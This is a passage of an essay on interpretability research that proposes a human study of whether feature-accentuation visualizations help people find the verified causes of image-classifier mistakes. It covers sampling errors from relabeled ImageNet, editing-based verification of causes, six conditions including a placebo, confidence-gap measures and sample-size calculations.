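Even a well-validated score stops being good evidence once a method optimizes it. If someone tuned synthesized images to raise the machine interpretability score, the images would become more like strongly activating photographs in DreamSim's features, whether or not people learned more from them. Zimmermann and colleagues hope a version of the score can be used to train more interpretable networks, but they warn that this could produce networks that score very well and remain obscure to people. Anyone who optimizes a score therefore has to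 test the result with people again.

Tests with people may not have to be so expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports cutting the cost of a human study of neuron explanations from an estimated $108,000 to $720 without losing accuracy. The study compared five methods for explaining vision neurons, and one was clearly the best. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) automates only the scoring. People look at a feature's images and describe them, and CLIP measures how well each description fits the images that most strongly activate the feature. CLIP can still give the wrong score to an unusual description such as "metal shutters", but the description comes from a person who looked at the images.

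## How should a study of misclassified images be designed?

Most experiments on errors have tested attribution maps or asked people to guess the model's wrong label. A better study would test whether feature accentuation helps people find the cause of an error when the researchers already know the cause. The design below is a proposal.

Van der Waa and colleagues recommend defining an explanation's purpose before testing it (summarized in *WebXAII*, 2025). In a study of misclassified images, the explanation should help someone identify what in a photograph caused the mistake and predict which other photographs will cause the same mistake.

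### Drawing the errors

The curtain and the arrows are striking examples, so we can learn little from them about how often accentuation helps. The researchers should instead draw errors at random, but a random sample of the images counted as errors under ImageNet's official labels would include many that the network classified correctly.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on a subset of ImageNet. In 298 cases, the panel judged that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the official label was at fault. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 networks and found that missing labels for other objects in the photograph explained up to 60% of a network's errors.

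Newer annotations make it much easier to remove such cases. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed more than one class, and 3.8% showed none. One of their examples is a barber shop with a television reflected in the mirror. A network that answered "television" would be wrong according to the original label, but it would have made no real mistake for a study to explain.

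Only 28,685 photographs have a single valid class that matches the original label. EfficientNetV2, a fairly accurate network, classifies 93.79% of them correctly, which leaves about 1,780 errors. An older network such as ResNet-50 would probably leave more. The researchers could draw 600 misclassified photographs at random and expect to lose perhaps half in the next step.

They should still look at each one, because the annotators labeled only objects that stand out at first sight. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters used example photographs of the classes to sort apparent errors into clear mistakes, correct answers and undecidable cases. The same three categories would work here, but trained reviewers should do the sorting. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowd workers because non-experts often can't judge these cases.

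A random sample of errors will include few like the barber shop. Of the 378 genuine mistakes left in Vasudevan and colleagues' analysis, 64% were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog. Only 13.8% were spurious correlations, where the network apparently relied on the surroundings or named something unlike the real object. A sample of 300 errors would include about 41 of these, enough for a rough separate estimate. If accentuation helps only with spurious correlations, its average benefit over all errors will be small, which matters to people who debug networks.

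### Verifying the cause by editing the photograph

Researchers must edit the curtain out of the photograph and run the network again before they can mark an answer about the curtain as right. Li and colleagues' agent can make such edits, and *LANCE* (2023) automates similar ones with a language model and a text-guided image editor.

As with counterfactuals, a changed prediction doesn't prove the cause. The lead of the wrong class is

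$$m(x) = f_{\text{truck}}(x) - f_{\text{barber shop}}(x)$$

and an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ reduces this lead by

$$m(x) - m(x') = \big[f_{\text{truck}}(x) - f_{\text{truck}}(x')\big] + \big[f_{\text{barber shop}}(x') - f_{\text{barber shop}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose the logits are 12 for truck and 10 for barber shop. Smoothing the curtain changes them to 8.5 and 10.5, while painting in a large barber's pole changes them to 12 and 14. Both edits reduce truck's lead by 4 and correct the classification, but only smoothing the curtain lowers the truck logit. The researchers should accept a proposed cause only if editing it stops the network from classifying the image as a truck and most of the reduction in the lead comes from a lower truck logit.

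The edit should replace the folds with something ordinary, such as a flat blind. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) warns that blacking out pixels can bias the result. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the paper's example of a flatworm photograph with random regions masked, which a network classified as a crossword puzzle. A black rectangle over the curtain might likewise remove one cause of the misclassification but add another.

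Image editors also make small changes that nobody requested. One control is to pass the photograph through the editor without requesting an edit. *PRISM* (2025) did this with medical images and found that the classifier's logits barely changed. Another control is to edit 19 other things in the photograph, such as the sign or the floor, by a similar amount. If the curtain were no different from them, its edit would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. With five suspects per photograph, at least one could pass by chance up to 25% of the time, so the researchers should repeat each successful edit with a different editor.

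The list of possible causes to test could easily favor one explanation method. If the researchers found the curtain by looking at accentuations, participants who saw accentuations would have an unfair advantage. But researchers who looked only at the photograph would miss any cause that only an explanation reveals. A fair solution is to run a pilot with every kind of explanation used in the study, collect the participants' suggestions, and test all of them without noting which explanation each came from. The pilot participants would not take part in the main study.

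For some errors, no suspect will pass, perhaps because the cause is spread over the whole image. The researchers should drop these photographs but report how many they dropped, since the results won't apply to such errors.

### Six conditions

Every participant should see the photograph, its correct class and the network's answer. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for people, the control condition contained no AI prediction. Its comparisons with the control therefore mix the effect of the prediction with the effect of the explanation. Showing everyone the network's answer avoids this problem and keeps an accentuation from scoring well merely by revealing that answer.

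| Condition | What participants also see | What comparing it with the visualization isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | nothing | the total effect, including any extra attention |
| Dataset examples | photographs of trucks that the network represents most like the barber shop | whether synthesis adds anything to real photographs |
| Attribution map | a Grad-CAM map for "truck" | the value of "what" in addition to "where" |
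| Visual counterfactual | a small realistic edit that makes the network answer "barber shop" | whether exaggerating the wrong class works better than removing it |
| Visualization | the photograph accentuated toward "truck" | – |
| Placebo visualization | the photograph accentuated toward another class, with the same caption | whether it matters what the picture shows |

The dataset examples should resemble the misclassified photograph, because the trucks with the highest logits may have nothing to do with curtains. Similar examples could be hard to beat. In the human results that *Beyond Proxy Metrics* uses as its reference, similar cases from the training data ranked first on both tasks, and attribution ranked below giving no explanation on one of them, though neither task involved images.

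The counterfactual should edit the image so that the classifier assigns it the right class. In *Looking in the mirror* (2025), for example, a classifier had mistaken a coat for a shirt, and the edit removed the coat's checkered pattern. The counterfactuals must come from an automatic method that has no access to the verified causes, because the researchers' own edit of the curtain would show participants the answer.

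Each person should take part in only one condition, because someone who has seen ten accentuations will look differently at a photograph shown without an explanation. Colin and colleagues separated their groups for this reason. *CoAX* (2026) gave each person two conditions but never put the condition without explanations second.

### The placebo

This study needs a placebo because accentuation can draw objects that aren't in the original image, as it did with the school bus on the iguana. For the barber shop, the placebo might be an accentuation toward "streetcar", which could turn the shop window into a row of passenger windows. Participants would read that it shows what led the network to classify the image as "truck".

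The placebo class has to be wrong but believable. Participants would recognize an iguana in the shop window as fake, while a "moving van" visualization might exaggerate the same folds as "truck" and be a good explanation. The researchers can use the verification edits to choose a class. If smoothing the curtain hardly changes the streetcar logit, a streetcar visualization is unlikely to emphasize the folds. The researchers should also match the amount of visible change and the area that the attribution mask leaves uncovered, so that the placebo doesn't look weaker than the real visualization. Because the study deceives participants, an ethics board should approve it, and participants should learn the truth afterward.

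Placebos are still uncommon in this field. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies compare explanations with no explanation, and it describes a proposal to use uninformative or random explanations as the baseline. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticizes the continued reliance on comparison groups that receive no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) included a placebo group in a study about when to claim Social Security, along with groups that received useful explanations or none.

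*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts in five experiments. The explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy in any of the experiments. A placebo control suggested that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said. The judges were language models, so people may react differently.

A placebo can also do harm. Colin and colleagues concluded from their irrelevant maps that a wrong explanation may be worse than none. If the streetcar picture misleads people, the real visualization could beat it without helping anyone. The researchers should therefore only claim that accentuation helps if it beats both the placebo and no explanation. Requiring both results means they don't need to correct for making two tests, although accentuation is somewhat less likely to pass both tests than either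 one alone.

### Measuring understanding and false understanding

One of the two main measures is whether participants can name the verified cause. They first describe it in their own words, then choose from four options. The wrong options should be suspected causes that failed the editing test, such as the striped pole or the shop's boxy shape, because these are visible in the photograph and plausible enough for someone to have suggested them. The choice gives a clear score, and the written answers show whether participants had the idea before they saw the options. Two people who don't know the participant's condition should grade the written answers, using a rule for whether "the curtain" is enough or the answer must mention its folds.

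The other main measure is whether participants can predict the network's next error. The explanation disappears, and participants see two new photographs of barber shops, one with a pleated awning and one with a flat blind. They choose the one they think the network will also misclassify as a truck, and the researchers score each choice against the network's actual output. The researchers should use real photographs where they can find them and edited ones otherwise, and report results for the two kinds separately.

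Both measures have right answers. This is the main recommendation of *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations with people. In one of its tasks, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time.

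A study of errors should show people the class names, because someone debugging a network knows both classes. Kim and colleagues hid the names in *HIVE* so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The new study can instead measure the effect of that knowledge with the group that sees no explanations. Colin and colleagues object that *HIVE* simplified some complicated explanations, which hides a disadvantage of those methods. The new study should therefore show each method's explanations as users would normally see them.

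*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for collecting fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which people differ greatly. Confidence is easier to define if participants state the probability that their answer is right. The gap between average confidence and actual accuracy then measures false understanding. Suppose these are the results for predicting the next error:

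| Condition | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Placebo | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Visualization | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

Both pictures raised confidence by 13 points, but only the real one raised accuracy, so measuring confidence alone would have made them look equally good. Researchers should ask for confidence before revealing any scores, because seeing their scores can change how people rate themselves. In *HIVE*, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how they had done.

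### How many people

A difference of 5 points means one more correct answer in every 20 errors, which is about the smallest benefit that would justify the effort of making accentuations. To tell an accuracy of $p_1 = 0.60$ from $p_2 = 0.55$, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

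independent answers, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two accuracies. For comparison, the 2.5-point advantage that *Feature Accentuation* reported over dataset examples would take about 6,150.

Answers from one person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives $k$ answers and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

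$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 50 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The study then needs about 5,290 answers per condition, which takes 106 people per condition and 636 people for all six. *HIVE* recruited 50 people for each study, a number that Kim and colleagues call relatively small.

At *HIVE*'s pay rate of $12 an hour, with one minute per error, paying the participants would cost about $6,400. Shorter sessions would cost less and be less tiring. With 25 answers per person, the factor falls to 2.2 and the study needs 135 people per condition, but they give about a third fewer answers in total.

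### Photographs are a sample too

The calculation so far treats people as a random sample but the photographs as fixed. If everyone saw the same 50 errors, recruiting more people would give a more precise estimate of how well accentuation works on those 50. It would not show whether the result holds for other errors, which is what someone debugging a network wants to know.

This matters because the benefit will vary. Accentuation might help a great deal with the curtain and mislead people about a dog. Suppose that the true benefit has a standard deviation of 15 points across photographs. With 50 photographs, chance in the selection alone gives the average benefit a standard error of

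$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power requires a total standard error of at most 1.8 points, which even an unlimited number of participants wouldn't achieve. With 106 people per condition, the power would be about 44%.

Ignoring the problem also produces false discoveries. If accentuation had no benefit on average but its effect varied this much between photographs, an analysis that treated the 50 photographs as fixed would find a significant difference about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

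More photographs are the remedy. With 300 errors, each participant could see a random 50 of them, and every error would appear in every condition. The power with 106 people would rise to about 71%, and 139 people per condition would bring it back to 80%. The analysis should then estimate

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_c + u_i + v_j + w_{jc}$$

where $P$ is the probability that person $i$ answers correctly about photograph $j$ in condition $c$. The term $\beta_c$ is the average effect of the condition, $u_i$ is the person's ability, $v_j$ is how easy the photograph is, and $w_{jc}$ is how much better or worse the condition works for that photograph than for others. Lukassen and colleagues included a term like $v_j$ in their main analysis. That isn't enough for this study, because $v_j$ only allows some photographs to be harder than others. The term $w_{jc}$ prevents a few photographs on which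 accentuation works well from passing for a general benefit.

A study of this size would be useful even if its result weren't significant. If the two groups scored the same, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points in either direction, which would rule out a 5-point benefit. But the values of 0.05 and 15 points are guesses, and researchers should replace them with estimates from the pilot before the main study begins. They should also use the pilot to check that the group without explanations isn't already scoring near 100%.

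*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of user studies, found that many lack methodological rigor and called for standard reporting guidelines and validated measures. Researchers running this study should publish the photographs, the edits used to verify each cause, and every individual answer. Others could then check whether the streetcar was a fair placebo, or test a new visualization method on the same misclassified images without repeating the other five conditions.
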